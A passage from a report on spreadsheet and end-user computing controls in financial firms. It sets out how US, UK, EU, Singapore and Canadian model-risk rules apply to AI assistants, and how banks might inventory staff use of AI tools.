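Software can also do the scoring. In Perry's example, a spreadsheet gets 10 points if a cell contains the word "Income" and 80 more if it holds a dollar value above 5 million, and a total of 90 makes it critical. This method is consistent and fast, but it is a poor guide to materiality because it measures the size of the numbers in the file, not how people use them.

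### The minimum controls

Once the firm knows which applications are critical, their owners have to control them. The bank's standards had six headings, and other firms' lists are similar. In *Controls over Spreadsheets for Financial Reporting in Practice*, Coster, Leon and colleagues (2011) asked US listed companies which of these controls they had for the spreadsheets they used to prepare their accounts. Thirty-eight companies took part, only four of them in financial services or insurance, and many of the 38 skipped some questions.

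| Control | What staff have to do | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Make sure that everyone uses the current copy | 19 of 31 had no procedure |
| Change control | Record, test and get approval for each change | 23 of 31 had no procedure for tracking changes |
| Access control | Limit who can open or edit the file | 23 of 32 had no procedure for setting access levels |
| Backup | Keep copies so that work can continue after a failure | 4 of 31 did not make them regularly |
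| Documentation | Explain what the file does and how to run it | 29 of 31 had no design and documentation standards |
| Testing | Show that the file gives correct results | 19 of 31 had no procedure for testing changes |

Almost every company made regular backups, which the IT department usually handled. The controls that most companies lacked were ones that users have to maintain themselves while doing other work. The companies named change control as the hardest.

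The energy company put a standard change log in every critical file and required staff to explain each change. Lemon and Ferguson warn that manual logs tend to break down over time, because they depend entirely on users and it is hard to check whether users have filled them in. For its most critical spreadsheets, the company therefore bought software that records changes automatically and alerts a reviewer to unusual ones. It also put passwords on its files. It knew that Excel passwords are fairly easy to crack, but used them mainly to signal that only authorised people should open the files.

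Locking formula cells is one of the easiest ways to protect a spreadsheet. In *Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko cites a survey of an Australian mining company in which about 30% of the spreadsheets had a number typed over a formula. The result may be right at the time but wrong the next time somebody uses the file. Locking prevents this, but in the studies Panko reviewed, users had locked formula cells in at most half of their spreadsheets.

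Wesleyan's actuaries had stronger controls before the new policy. Every spreadsheet in their valuation folder had three extra sheets, one for sign-offs and version history, one for the checks staff had made, and one for instructions. A macro checked that staff had filled them in, and the department head strictly enforced the rule.

Adding controls to an old spreadsheet can be much harder. Chambers and Hamill tried this with the bank's reconciliation spreadsheet, which staff had to edit by hand to make up for faults in the original reports. The only way to test the result would have been to produce the whole report again independently. The team had to rebuild the application so that staff could show control over each stage of the editing.

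They concluded that a firm often cannot "simply wrap controls around an existing application" and may have to rework the process behind it. Business departments rarely have the skills to do this, so they need help from IT, and the long queue for IT work was one reason they had built the spreadsheets. This is probably the most important practical finding in either case study. The cost of control depends more on how many files staff can run only by hand than on the total number of files.

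The bank also tried training. More than 70 people came to three two-hour sessions on good practice in Excel. All of them used the program regularly, but only five had taken a course in it, and none knew about its formula-checking tool. Seven people took a pilot course and exam in safe spreadsheet use, and two months later all reported that it had changed how they worked. Staff clearly wanted training, but nobody measured errors, so it is unknown whether the training reduced them.

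Short rules may be easier for staff to follow than long standards. Balson (2010), in *Changing User Attitudes to Reduce Spreadsheet Risk*, describes a division of fewer than 100 people at a large financial services company where lists of dos and don'ts had not worked. The company replaced them with three guidelines: spreadsheets should be easy to check, they should be safe to use, and business rules should be kept out of program code. Balson saw cleaner models and better testing in the groups that took up the guidelines, but not all local managers were keen, and the company kept no formal records.

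### Independent review

The energy company required an independent reviewer to validate each application before anyone used it and periodically afterward. An independent reviewer also had to check every change to an application's structure or calculations. The reviewer needs the file, its documentation and a list of tests, and produces a signed record of what passed and what needs correcting.

Many firms do less than this. In the survey by Coster and colleagues, 15 of 26 companies had a formal review process, but only six had independent review groups. The reviewers often knew more about spreadsheets than about the business. Seven of 23 companies rated their reviewers' knowledge of the subject as minimal or none. A reviewer with little knowledge of the subject can confirm that a formula adds up the right cells but may not notice that it applies the wrong accounting rule.

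The experiments with planted mistakes showed that even good reviewers miss a large share of errors when they read through a file. Glancing at the results to see whether they look reasonable is even less effective. In *Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko compares it to drinking whiskey for a cold. Wesleyan's Finance department defended its lack of testing by saying that auditors and other professionals would challenge a suspicious result, but that helps only when a wrong number looks suspicious.

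Thorne and Collins recommend comparing a spreadsheet's result with a figure from an independent source. Crypto.com, a cryptocurrency exchange, once transferred A$10.5 million by mistake when making a refund. Nobody had compared the amount paid with the amount due, and the error went unnoticed for seven months. This check takes little skill and doesn't require anyone to understand the spreadsheet, but there may be no independent figure for a complicated valuation.

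### Recertification and replacement

Owners must periodically confirm that an application's inventory entry is still correct. At Wesleyan this happens once a year. Each month the Data Governance team sends managers a list of applications due for review, and the managers confirm that each is still in use and fit for purpose. Early responses showed that staff had retired some applications and that others had new owners.

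This keeps the list accurate with little effort, but it does not test the spreadsheet. The manager has to submit a new assessment only after a substantial change, so an old error may remain in an unchanged file. Thorne and Collins describe a spreadsheet for the ventilation of a children's hospital in Edinburgh that contained an error for eight years before anyone saw its effects. The finished building was unsafe to open and needed £16 million of further work. A yearly confirmation that the file was still in use would not have revealed the error.

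Some applications are best moved out of spreadsheets. AIB Capital Markets sorted its critical applications by the work they needed, from documentation and testing to moving them to another platform or replacing them. Wesleyan's three most urgent cases included an unsupported Access database from 2003 that handled a substantial amount of business, and a group of personnel spreadsheets that staff copied data between by hand. The firm began looking for new systems to replace both.

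The bank could rarely replace anything soon because of the queue for IT work. Replacement also seems rare elsewhere. None of the 26 companies that answered Coster and colleagues' question had turned a spreadsheet into a server-based application, and 18 of 23 used at least as many spreadsheets for financial reporting as before Sarbanes-Oxley. An inventory can still help make the case for a new system. One Wesleyan manager, whom the team had expected to resist the controls, welcomed them because they let her justify replacing her department's system.

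### Who owns the problem and who pays

The bank's project failed for organizational rather than technical reasons. Everyone agreed that managers owned the risk in their own departments, but someone also had to maintain the inventory, set standards, run the training and pay for software. Operational Risk and IT were the obvious candidates, but neither would take overall responsibility. The executives then changed, management withdrew its support for central control of these applications, and the project ended early.

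By then it had dealt with the auditors' comment and produced the bank's first inventory of critical applications. Chambers and Hamill conclude that finding the applications and reducing their risks was easier than getting the organisation to agree on who should do what. Most managers did not feel responsible for the problem because they believed their own applications were well controlled or unimportant. Even the members of the project's steering committee were uncomfortable requiring a qualification from the people who ran critical spreadsheets, although they agreed that bus drivers need a stricter licence than car drivers.

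AIB Capital Markets divided the work more clearly in a policy it planned to adopt in 2008. The business owner is responsible for the application, Operational Risk decides whether a department may build critical applications, and IT is responsible only for the technical framework that holds them. AIB Capital Markets also charged each business area for the work on its applications, which gives managers a reason to declare fewer of them.

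The energy company had about 900 critical applications, and bringing each one up to standard took three to five days of work on average. That comes to 2,700 to 4,500 working days, or roughly a year's work for 12 to 20 people, not counting the work of maintaining the controls. At AIB Capital Markets, the outside consultancy alone supplied a project manager and six analysts. Recording an application in Wesleyan's pilots took only about ten minutes, so the list is by far the quickest part of the regime, and a firm can easily complete it and then run out of money for the controls.

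Wesleyan had firmer support from senior management. The chief operating officer sponsored the policy, the chief risk officer approved the results, and departments had to put the repairs in their business plans for 2019. Most departments accepted this, but resistance was strongest when a poor rating meant an entry in the firm's risk register, because Internal Audit would then see the problem and executives would eventually hear of it. Turner's team encouraged departments to avoid an entry by adding controls first.

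The register thus gave managers a strong reason to act, which the bank had lacked. But managers scored their own applications, and the register also gave them a reason to score generously. Mann, a spreadsheet developer with more than 25 years in financial services, has found that the managers who take these policies seriously are normally those who have already had trouble with a bad spreadsheet. The others need some pressure from above, and if that pressure depends on self-assessment, someone independent has to check a sample of the answers.

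### Whether the controls reduce errors

No independent study appears to have measured a firm's errors or losses before and after it introduced these controls, and the existing evidence is indirect.

Wesleyan reported that some applications moved from red to amber or green between March and May 2019. But the rating depends partly on the controls, so a department can improve it by writing documentation or restricting access without reducing errors in the spreadsheet. The firm also knew of no earlier failures, so it could not show that losses had fallen. Chambers and Hamill wanted to count actual losses from errors but reported only the share of each department's critical applications that had no quality checks.

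Surveys have mostly asked which controls firms have. Of the 24 companies that answered a survey by Coster and colleagues, 11 had found staff breaking company rules on spreadsheets during internal reviews, and five had found spreadsheet errors in their financial statements the same way. The rules did not prevent every error, but the survey did not compare companies with strong controls to companies with weak ones. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because a company with better reviews finds more of its errors.

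The long record of public failures is also ambiguous evidence about whether controls work. Thorne and Collins note that the failures have continued even though researchers have recommended most of the remedies for two decades, and they think many organisations still do not identify their critical spreadsheets. *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* (Rittweger and Langan, 2010) found few or unenforced controls among 19 participants in Ireland. If firms have not applied the controls, the continuing failures are not evidence that the controls do not work.

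Tests of single practices have given mixed results. In *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000), Panko noted that nobody had shown by experiment that the recommended ways of building spreadsheets reduced errors, and that only inspecting every cell had proved effective. *An Evaluation of a Structured Spreadsheet Development Methodology* (2008) reports three tests on groups of 12 to 22 students. In two of them, average errors fell by more than half between the first and second stages (from 3.8 to 1.4 in one), but in the third they barely changed. In *From Good Practices to Effective Policies for Preventing Errors in Spreadsheets* (2011), Kulesz found that experts' recommendations often conflicted and that companies writing a policy had no scientifically tested rules to draw on.

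The most encouraging evidence comes from 25 spreadsheets that Powell and his colleagues audited with the builders' help. All five from one organisation, a small consulting company, were free of errors, compared with four of the 20 from the other organisations. Croll (2008), in *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence*, puts the probability of this happening by chance at about 0.03%. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but that figure is too low because Croll picked out the company after seeing the results, and any of the five organisations might have stood out.

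It is less clear why the company did so well. Croll supposes that it had a rigorous process for building and testing its spreadsheets, but he did not examine that process. The auditors credited highly educated staff and a culture that demanded excellence. The company also chose which files to submit. The result shows that people can build large spreadsheets without errors, but it isn't evidence that an inventory or a change log would bring a bank to the same standard.

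Croll proposes a test that any firm could run. The firm would pick five important spreadsheets at random, inspect them thoroughly and pass only if none had an error that changed a result. In the other four organisations, 45% of the files met that standard, so a similar firm would pass about 2% of the time. Five files are enough to identify an excellent firm but too few to measure improvement. If controls raised the share of clean files from 45% to 80%, the firm would still fail two times in three. To show reliably that the share had risen from 45% to 65%, it would have to inspect nearly 100 files before the change and nearly 100 after it. The cost may be one reason nobody seems to have done this.

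## The rules behind spreadsheet controls, and whether they cover AI assistants

Firms usually adopted spreadsheet controls because an auditor or a supervisor wanted them, with little evidence that the controls reduced errors. Some of the rules behind these requests apply to any tool that staff use for a particular purpose, such as preparing accounts, so they cover AI assistants without rewording. Other rules depend on how the tool works, and regulators have had to decide whether those cover AI assistants.

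### Sarbanes-Oxley and the auditors

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 404, managers of companies listed in the US must report each year on whether their internal controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, the external auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Section 404 does not mention spreadsheets, but many companies used them to prepare their accounts, so managers had to show that those files were under control.

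PwC's 2004 paper, *The Use of Spreadsheets*, advised companies to list their spreadsheets, rate each one by its use and complexity, decide which controls each rating required, compare these with the controls already in place, and plan how to close the gaps. US bank supervisors had left the inventory and the risk rating out of their 1988 statement. The paper had no legal force, but companies had good reason to follow it because PwC was one of the few firms whose auditors would be judging their controls.

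Section 404 covers AI tools wherever they affect the accounts. If an accountant asks an assistant to calculate a provision for bad debts and enters the answer in the ledger, the company needs a control over that figure, as it would if the figure came from a spreadsheet. Section 404 does not apply if the accountant uses the assistant to summarise a meeting. It also does not cover much of a bank's important work, as AIB Capital Markets found when it listed its critical applications.

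### The 2011 US guidance on models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk management, known by the Fed's reference number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets.

The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a comparison of the old and new guidance by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, quotes this wording. A spreadsheet could meet this definition, and the agencies warned that spreadsheets and other user-built applications producing such estimates were "particularly prone to model risk".

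A spreadsheet that estimated future losses on a loan portfolio was therefore a model. The bank was supposed to have it independently validated and review it at least once a year. A spreadsheet that only added up the loans was probably not a model and came under the bank's EUC policy, if the bank had one.

SR 11-7 was guidance, so a bank did not break the law just by departing from it. But the agencies tied parts of it to "supervisory expectations", and Sullivan & Cromwell point out that this left it unclear how examiners would treat a bank that didn't follow it.

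### Risk data and desktop applications

During the 2008 financial crisis, many large banks could not quickly add up how much they stood to lose if a particular counterparty failed. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree international standards, responded in 2013 with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, usually called BCBS 239.

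The committee accepted that banks would keep using spreadsheets for this work. It wants banks that rely on manual processes and desktop applications, such as spreadsheets and databases, to have "effective mitigants" and gives "end-user computing policies and procedures" as an example. Banks should also document their manual processes and explain why any workaround is appropriate.

BCBS 239 applies to the world's largest banks, which had until January 2016 to comply, and the Basel Committee recommends that national supervisors extend it to large domestic banks. The committee has no legal powers, so enforcement depends on each bank's own supervisor. The principles could cover a risk analyst's use of an AI assistant to collect exposures from several reports, since this is a manual process for producing risk data, but they don't cover the analyst's use of it for emails.

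### What SS1/23 covers

The UK's SS1/23 is a supervisory statement on model risk, not a rule specifically about spreadsheets. It comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, and has applied since 17 May 2024. According to the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), it covers only UK-incorporated banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. It therefore excludes small banks that use the standard formulas, as well as insurers such as Wesleyan.

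In explaining what it means by a model, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) groups end-user computing applications with calculators and other calculation methods as "quantitative methods". If a quantitative method supports business decisions, the PRA considers it good practice to test that it is implemented and used correctly. Models are the quantitative methods that produce estimates, forecasts, predictions or projections. For these, the PRA also wants firms to check that the assumptions are valid and that the model suits the decision it supports. The people who validate a model should have no part in building it and no stake in its approval.

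The PRA recommends testing ordinary spreadsheets. If a spreadsheet meets the PRA's definition of a model, the heavier requirements of SS1/23 apply. The PRA adds that rule-based methods can become complex enough to raise similar concerns.

A supervisory statement sets out what the PRA expects and is not itself a binding rule. But the PRA expects each firm to make a senior manager responsible for its overall approach to model risk, which gives supervisors a specific person to question.

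### How far supervision changed practice

Large banks have been slow to meet these standards. The Basel Committee reported in November 2023 that only two of 31 global systemically important banks fully complied with BCBS 239, nearly eight years after the deadline. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, examined 25 of them and in 2018 called their work on the principles unsatisfactory. In May 2024 it published a guide to the minimum it expected. A bank can fail on these principles for reasons unrelated to spreadsheets, so the results are only a rough measure of EUC controls.

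Sarbanes-Oxley and annual audits put pressure on listed companies to control their spreadsheets, but Coster and colleagues still found patchy controls in a survey published nine years after the act became law.

Regulators have rarely fined banks specifically over spreadsheets. In 2013, US and UK regulators fined JPMorgan about $920 million over the London Whale trading losses, mainly for poor oversight and weak controls on how traders valued their positions.

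In October 2020 the OCC fined Citibank $400 million for long-standing failures in risk management, data governance and internal controls. Its announcement did not mention spreadsheets. *OCC Steps Up Scrutiny of EUCs at Financial Institutions*, published by Mitratech, which sells software for controlling end-user computing (EUC) applications, describes a fine of the same size on an unnamed American bank and claims that EUC applications "featured heavily" in the problems. In July 2024 the OCC fined Citibank another $75 million because it had made too little progress. The case is only weak evidence that supervisors will punish poor EUC controls, though it is good evidence that they will punish poor data.

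Supervisors seem to act on spreadsheets when the spreadsheets contribute to another problem, such as a trading loss or unreliable reports. If supervisors treat unapproved AI use the same way, a bank may hear little from them about it until customer data has leaked or a bad decision has come to light.

### What the US agencies changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Fed issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but say it may also matter to a smaller bank that uses many complex models.

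The agencies now define a model as a "complex" quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theories. They dropped mathematical theories from the definition, and they exclude "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets" and rule-based software that uses none of the listed theories. The new chapter on validation also has no equivalent of the old warning about spreadsheets.

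The new definition still covers some Excel spreadsheets. JPMorgan's VaR spreadsheets would count as a model because they applied statistical theory to estimate losses, even though their famous mistake was simple arithmetic. A spreadsheet like the one with the missing minus sign at Fidelity's Magellan fund probably would not, although ordinary mistakes of that kind cause most of the known public failures. A bank that relaxed its EUC controls because of the new definition would be relaxing them where many of the errors occur.

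In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, which still covers older kinds of AI. They leave the controls for excluded tools to a bank's own risk management and governance, so an AI assistant still needs whatever controls the bank's policies call for. Sullivan & Cromwell read the footnote the same way.

The exclusion makes less difference to most everyday use, because the 2011 definition already required a quantitative output, so an assistant that summarised a contract was never clearly a model. It matters more when staff ask for a number. The guidance applies if a bank uses a conventional statistical model to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, but not if it uses a language model to produce the same estimate for the same decision.

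The agencies also state that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In another footnote, they say supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk badly. An examiner therefore cannot criticise a bank merely for having no model inventory, although the agencies now describe keeping one as common industry practice. The examiner can still object if the bank is at risk because it does not know which models it relies on.

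### Arguments over leaving AI out

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the change soon afterwards in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said that supervisors had gradually extended the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technology might need a different approach. She also said that banks already had other risk management practices to guide their use of AI, and that she did not want guidance to stop smaller banks from adopting it.

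Putting every use of an AI assistant through full validation would also be expensive and would reveal little about whether staff were using it sensibly. Validators of a conventional model examine the theory behind it and compare its estimates with what happened. A bank cannot examine in much detail how an outside company built its language model. It can check a forecast of loan defaults against actual defaults a year later, but a draft email has no later outcome to compare it with.

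*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, grants that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful adoption, but criticizes the agencies for removing a framework without replacing it. Examiners can still ask how a bank tests and monitors its AI tools, and the bank now has to work out an acceptable answer for itself.

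The essay's questions about staff use are more useful than its general warning. One is whether a bank has a list of every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and personal accounts. Another is whether it can show that employees are not entering confidential client information. A bank with a policy against unapproved tools also needs evidence that staff follow it. These questions would have been just as hard to answer under SR 11-7, which was about models that a bank knew it had.

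The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that SR 11-7 is a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That does not make the guidance binding on banks, because the Act defines a rule broadly so that agencies have to report their actions to Congress. The essay is less convincing on the law because it treats the finding as a sign of the guidance's real force.

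A better objection is that the agencies drew the line by technology, even though their own guidance bases materiality on a model's purpose and how much its output affects the bank. A language model used to estimate loan defaults could score high on both and still fall outside the guidance. The bank's general governance is supposed to catch such a case, and it may well do so at a large bank with an experienced risk department, but a bank that is bad at finding its own risks has less protection.

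Some politicians want the agencies to do more. State attorneys general have asked Congress to go in the opposite direction from the agencies on AI agents, as Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged the regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, arguing that the policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

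The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. In mid-May the law firm Orrick (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

### What US examiners now ask

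Examiners were already asking about AI before the request. By June, it had become a standing topic in every routine examination by the OCC and the Federal Reserve, according to Tolomia (2026), which cites a Reuters report. The examiners were mostly gathering facts and had not required particular practices. They concentrated on higher-risk work such as lending, customer verification and sanctions screening, which suggests that staff use of AI for drafting and summarising was not their main concern.

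State supervisors followed in September, when their association, the CSBS, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of which are far below the $30 billion threshold in the federal guidance.

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC now uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) says the framework is mainly relevant to generative AI and agents, which the April guidance left out.

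The framework suggests judging a use of AI by the harm a failure could do, how much power the bank has given it to act, and how closely people supervise it, more than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This approach largely avoids the problem of using the type of technology to decide which tools need controls, and it is close to how firms already rated spreadsheets.

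Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes other controls familiar from spreadsheet policies: a complete inventory linked to named owners, a risk assessment before a tool goes into use and after any material change, testing, and independent challenge. The OCC also adds subjects that spreadsheet policies did not need to cover. For example, a bank may specify which data and systems a tool can reach and what actions it can take, and may set rules for the information that prompts, outputs and logs contain.

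The OCC does not expect banks to measure themselves against the framework, which creates no enforceable standards, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably study it closely anyway, because it shows them what an examiner might ask. The framework is written largely for tools that a bank has decided to use. A bank can write down the permitted purpose of an assistant it has approved, but not of a chatbot it does not know about.

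### Other US rules that still apply

Even if no model guidance covers an AI assistant, an employee can break other rules by using it. For example, a loan officer might paste an applicant's income records into a public chatbot, ask for a summary and then recommend refusing the loan.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires banks to protect customers' personal information, including when an employee copies it into a chatbot. When a bank refuses a loan, Regulation B, which implements the federal law against credit discrimination, requires it to give the applicant the specific main reasons. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, a trade blog, points out that using a complicated model does not excuse the bank from giving them. If a loan officer relied on an AI summary that left out part of the applicant's income, the bank may not know the real reason for its decision.

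The agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties covers AI companies that supply a bank, but it fits this case badly. It explains how to choose, contract with and monitor suppliers, and nobody at the bank chose this one. The agencies have proposed new guidance and in November gave the public more time to comment, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

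These laws make no exception for AI, and they apply whether or not the bank approved the tool. But they protect only particular things, such as customers' data and applicants' rights. If an analyst's AI assistant invents a figure in an internal strategy paper, the bank may not have broken any of these laws.

### The UK, the EU, Singapore and Canada

Other authorities have put the boundary in different places.

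| Place | Main text | Force | Everyday use of an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | SR 26-2 and the OCC's framework for examiners | Not binding | Left to the bank's own governance |
| UK | SS1/23 | Supervisory expectation for banks with approved capital models | Covered only if the assistant acts as a model |
| EU | AI Act and Digital Operational Resilience Act | Binding law | Partly covered, through staff training and IT security |
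| Singapore | Guidelines on AI risk, proposed in November 2025 | Guidance that supervisors take into account | Covered as proposed, in proportion to risk |
| Canada | Guideline E-23, from May 2027 | Supervisory expectation | Probably covered, with light controls for low-risk uses |

In the UK, whether an AI assistant counts as a model may depend on what the employee asks it. The PRA's definition of a model is close to the old US one, but it allows qualitative outputs, so an answer in words could qualify. The PRA also describes model outputs as estimates, forecasts, predictions or projections. A summary of an applicant's records is none of these, but an answer to "how likely is this person to default?" is an estimate, produced by a statistical technique and used in a business decision. On that reading, SS1/23 could cover some of a loan officer's questions and not others within one conversation.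 A bank could not run a control that worked like this, so it would need a simpler rule about which decisions staff may use an assistant for.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance. A general assistant is not designed for either, but an organisation that uses one for a high-risk purpose can take on the legal duties of a provider, which normally fall on the company that developed the system. For ordinary drafting, the most relevant part of the Act is a duty to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough. The European Commission proposed loosening that duty in November 2025.

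The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, is closer to the spreadsheet regime. Its detailed rules require a firm's procedures for acquiring, developing and maintaining IT systems to also cover systems that users develop or manage outside the IT department, in proportion to the risk. In effect, this is a legal requirement to control EUC applications. It seems to cover an AI agent that an employee has set up to process invoices. It is harder to apply to a question typed into a chatbot, because the employee has not developed or managed a system.

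In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on broader guidelines that would apply to all financial institutions and include generative AI and agents. Firms would have to identify where they use AI, keep an inventory, and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The guidelines would cover an employee's AI assistant, though a low rating would mean light controls. Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence in itself, but MAS can take it into account when it assesses a firm's risk.

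Canada took almost the opposite approach to the US. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI methods and requires only that a model process data to generate results. Those results need not be numbers, so an assistant that summarises loan files could count as a model. OSFI expects controls to match the risk, so a bank could apply light controls to most everyday uses, but it would first have to decide which uses are low-risk.

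Canadian and Singaporean firms may therefore have to include assistants in an inventory, while a US bank can decide whether to list them. However, a broad definition does not make the tools easier to find when, for example, an employee uses a chatbot on a personal phone.

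## Finding and listing the AI tools that staff use

A spreadsheet inventory lists files, but staff can use an AI assistant without creating a file. A bank therefore has to decide what to list before it starts looking for AI use.

### What counts as one entry

In an invented example, a credit analyst at a bank uses AI five times in a week:

- On Monday the analyst gives a borrower's annual results to the bank's approved assistant and asks for a summary.
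- On Tuesday, as every week, the analyst runs a saved prompt (a stored set of instructions) in the same assistant. It extracts figures from borrowers' accounts for a table that goes to the credit committee.
- On Wednesday the analyst asks a public chatbot, from a personal account, to explain a clause in a loan contract.
- On Thursday a document reader that the bank approved years ago offers to summarise a property valuation, and the analyst accepts.
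- On Friday an agent that the analyst set up in the approved assistant reads reports from borrowers and updates the list of loans to watch.

The length of the inventory depends on the unit the bank chooses.

| Unit | Entries for this week | What the entry captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 3 (assistant, chatbot, document reader) | Supplier, contract, where data goes | What the analyst used it for |
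| Account | 2 (work, personal) | Who used it, and whether the bank's contract applies | What the analyst used it for |
| Saved prompt | 1 | Instructions that someone can read and test | Everything the analyst typed afresh |
| Recurring use | 2 (committee table, watch list) | Purpose, owner, materiality | Single questions |
| Agent | 1 | Access rights and permitted actions | All use of assistants |

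Much of the published advice is about products. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, recommends a catalogue of approved and tested AI tools. In the Communications of the ACM article *The Real Significant Threat of Shadow AI*, David Kuo, an executive director at Wells Fargo, advises leaders to define and document the tools they want to use. Staff can use such a list to see which tools are allowed, but it would omit the public chatbot. It would also have only one entry for the approved assistant, just as a spreadsheet inventory built this way would have only one entry for Excel. That entry would cover both Monday's summary and the committee's table, although a mistake in the table could do far more harm.

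The account an analyst uses matters because the bank's contract may cover a chatbot under a work login but not under a personal one. A saved prompt is most like a spreadsheet file, since a colleague can read it and keep old versions. But people type most requests from scratch, and the same prompt can serve both trivial and critical purposes.

For AI tools, the recurring use is the best item to list in place of the file. A use such as "extracting figures from borrowers' accounts for the credit committee" has an owner, a purpose and a level of materiality, which is what a spreadsheet inventory records. The entry also remains valid if the analyst switches to a different AI assistant. Under Singapore's proposed guidelines, firms would similarly be expected to rate each use.

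A list of uses is hard to complete because nobody can search for a use, so each one is listed only if someone describes it. The list also excludes single questions, though a wrong answer on Wednesday about the loan contract could lead to a bad decision. A bank cannot list every question, so it needs a general rule about what staff may ask and a trigger for creating an entry. The trigger could be the second time that AI output goes into the same report, since spreadsheets became critical through this kind of repetition.

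Each agent needs its own entry, even if it rarely runs, because it has access rights and can act on them. *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) reports that UBS said in October it had given employees more than 12,700 personal AI agents. Wesleyan needed ten minutes for each spreadsheet entry. At that rate, listing UBS's agents by hand would take about 2,100 hours, more than a year of one person's time. A bank that issues the agents itself can avoid most of that work by having software fill in each agent's owner and access rights, but the employee would still have to explain what the agent is for.

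A bank therefore needs a list of products and a list of recurring uses, with each use linked to its product. The saved prompt belongs in the entry for the use, as part of its documentation.

### AI features in software the bank has already approved

Thursday's summary is the hardest of the five to classify, because the bank approved the document reader before it contained any AI. Suppliers often add a summary button or a drafting assistant in a routine update. The bank signs no new contract and installs no new product, and only the version number changes in its software records. When the bank first assessed the program, it may have assumed that the program only displayed documents, but the new feature may send them to another company's language model.

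In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) call this "unassessed capability expansion" and treat it as one of three main ways in which unapproved AI weakens security. They interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water operators.

Banks had a milder version of this problem with Excel, because an employee who built a spreadsheet knew that it existed. Suppliers build embedded features, and employees may not realise that these features use AI or that anyone should have assessed them. A form asking staff which AI tools they use will probably miss these features.

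A bank can ask suppliers, and the IT staff who administer their software, which products include AI features. It could add a field for these features to the software list it already keeps, require suppliers to give notice before they switch on a new one, and check the field after each major update. The bank can complete this part of its AI inventory without relying on what employees admit.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a survey of UK financial firms in October 2026. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems firms reported and 53% of those they considered highly material, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). About a third of respondents said their use of external systems was held back because they could see too little of how the systems worked. The figures would omit any AI features that firms had not noticed.

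### How common unapproved use is

The most widely quoted figures come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The researchers work at the University of Melbourne, and the consulting firm KPMG paid part of the cost. They collected the answers between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), so the results are nearly two years old.

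In a survey of employees, 58% said they intentionally used AI tools at work regularly, meaning at least every few months. Only 31% used them weekly or daily. In advanced economies, where most large banks are based, 49% were regular users.

Of the employees who used AI, 44% had done so in ways that broke their employer's policies or guidelines, and 61% had avoided revealing that they had used it. Both figures include people who answered "rarely". The shares who answered at least "sometimes" were 31% and 42%. Since 27% of employees never used AI, the 44% comes to about a third of all employees.

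Breaking a policy also differs from using an unapproved tool. An employee can break a policy by misusing an approved assistant, or use a public chatbot without breaking any rule if the firm has no policy. About 70% of the AI users relied on free public tools and 42% on tools from their employer (they could choose both), but only about two in five employees said their employer had a policy or guidance on generative AI.

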